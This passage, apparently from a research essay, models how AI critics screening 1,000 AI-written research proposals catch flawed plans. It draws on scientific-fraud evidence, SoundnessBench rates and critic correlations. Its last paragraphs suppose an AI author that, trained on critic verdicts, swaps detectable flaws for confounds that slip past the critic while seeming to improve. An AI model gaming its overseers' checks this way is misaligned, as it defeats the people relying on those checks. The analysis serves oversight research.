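The closest human evidence on deliberate concealment is the record of scientific fraud. Carlisle's audit suggests that even an expert who sees only the manuscripts misses most of the false data that spreadsheets of individual patient data would reveal, and detects false data much less often than reviewers detect planted errors.

Carlsmith explains why motive matters with the example of an employee who writes code. Checks that catch innocent bugs but miss deliberate ones might still be good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee. Peer reviewers rely on this kind of trust, as did the Swiss authorities who approved animal experiments without asking about randomisation. Good evidence of an AI model's intentions may be harder to get, so the checks on its work would have to be stricter.

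One advantage a developer has over a journal editor is that it can record what an AI author does instead of asking for the data afterwards. For finished studies, past fraud cases predict that AI critics will do poorly with the text alone and better with raw records. Those cases are less useful for predicting how critics will do with proposals, which have no data to examine.

### Screening 1,000 proposals

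Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 AI-written proposals, of which 200 are seriously flawed, and uses a critic to decide which to run. The critic stops 65% of the flawed proposals and 25% of the sound ones. These rates are close to GPT-5.4's for weak and strong proposals in *SoundnessBench*, though newer models may do better.

The critic stops 130 of the 200 flawed plans and 200 of the 800 sound ones. This lowers the share of flawed plans among those the laboratory runs from 20% to about 10%, but most of the plans the critic stops are sound.

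The laboratory then adds a second critic with the same rates and stops any plan that either critic objects to. If the two are independent, a flawed plan has a 0.35 × 0.35 = 12% chance of passing both, so about 25 get through. A sound plan has a 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% chance, so the critics stop 350 sound plans. If the second critic is a copy that makes the same judgements, the results stay the same as with one critic. The table also shows two cases in between, using the correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 from Gorbett and colleagues and assuming they apply to false alarms as well as misses.

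| Critics | Flawed plans that pass (of 200) | Sound plans stopped (of 800) | Flawed share of plans that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| One | 70 | 200 | 10.4% |
| Two, independent | 25 | 350 | 5.2% |
| Two, different families (*ρ* = 0.26) | 36 | 311 | 6.9% |
| Two, same family (*ρ* = 0.36) | 41 | 296 | 7.5% |
| Two, identical judgements | 70 | 200 | 10.4% |

In this example, choosing the second critic from a different family stops only about five more flawed plans. If the second critic misses the same 70 flawed plans as the first but its false alarms are independent, adding it makes things worse, because the laboratory loses another 150 sound plans and catches no more flaws.

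The human experts in *SoundnessBench* stopped about 92% of the weak proposals and 42% of the strong ones. At those rates, one expert per plan would let 16 flawed plans through and stop 336 sound ones. Both numbers are slightly lower than with two independent critics, but the experts may have done well partly because they shared the preferences that shaped the labels.

People could also read only the plans that the critics stop, to rescue the sound ones. At four hours each, the 330 plans stopped by a single critic would take 1,320 hours, and the roughly 525 stopped by two independent critics would take 2,100. This would not catch the flawed plans that the critics had passed.

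The numbers change again if the author trains on the critic's verdicts. Suppose 100 of the flawed plans contain a discrepancy, which a single critic catches 90% of the time, and the other 100 contain a confound, which it catches 40% of the time. The average detection rate is still 65%, and 10 + 60 = 70 flawed plans pass. If training removes the discrepancies but not the confounds, only 60 flawed plans pass, even though the critic's detection rate has dropped to 40%.

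But training might instead replace the discrepancies with confounds, for example because confounded plans promise clearer results. All 200 flawed plans would then contain a confound, and 120 would pass, up from 70. The critic would stop 265 plans in the first case and 280 in the second, down from 330. A laboratory that looked only at how often the critic objected would think the author had improved in both cases, even though more flawed plans got through in the second.
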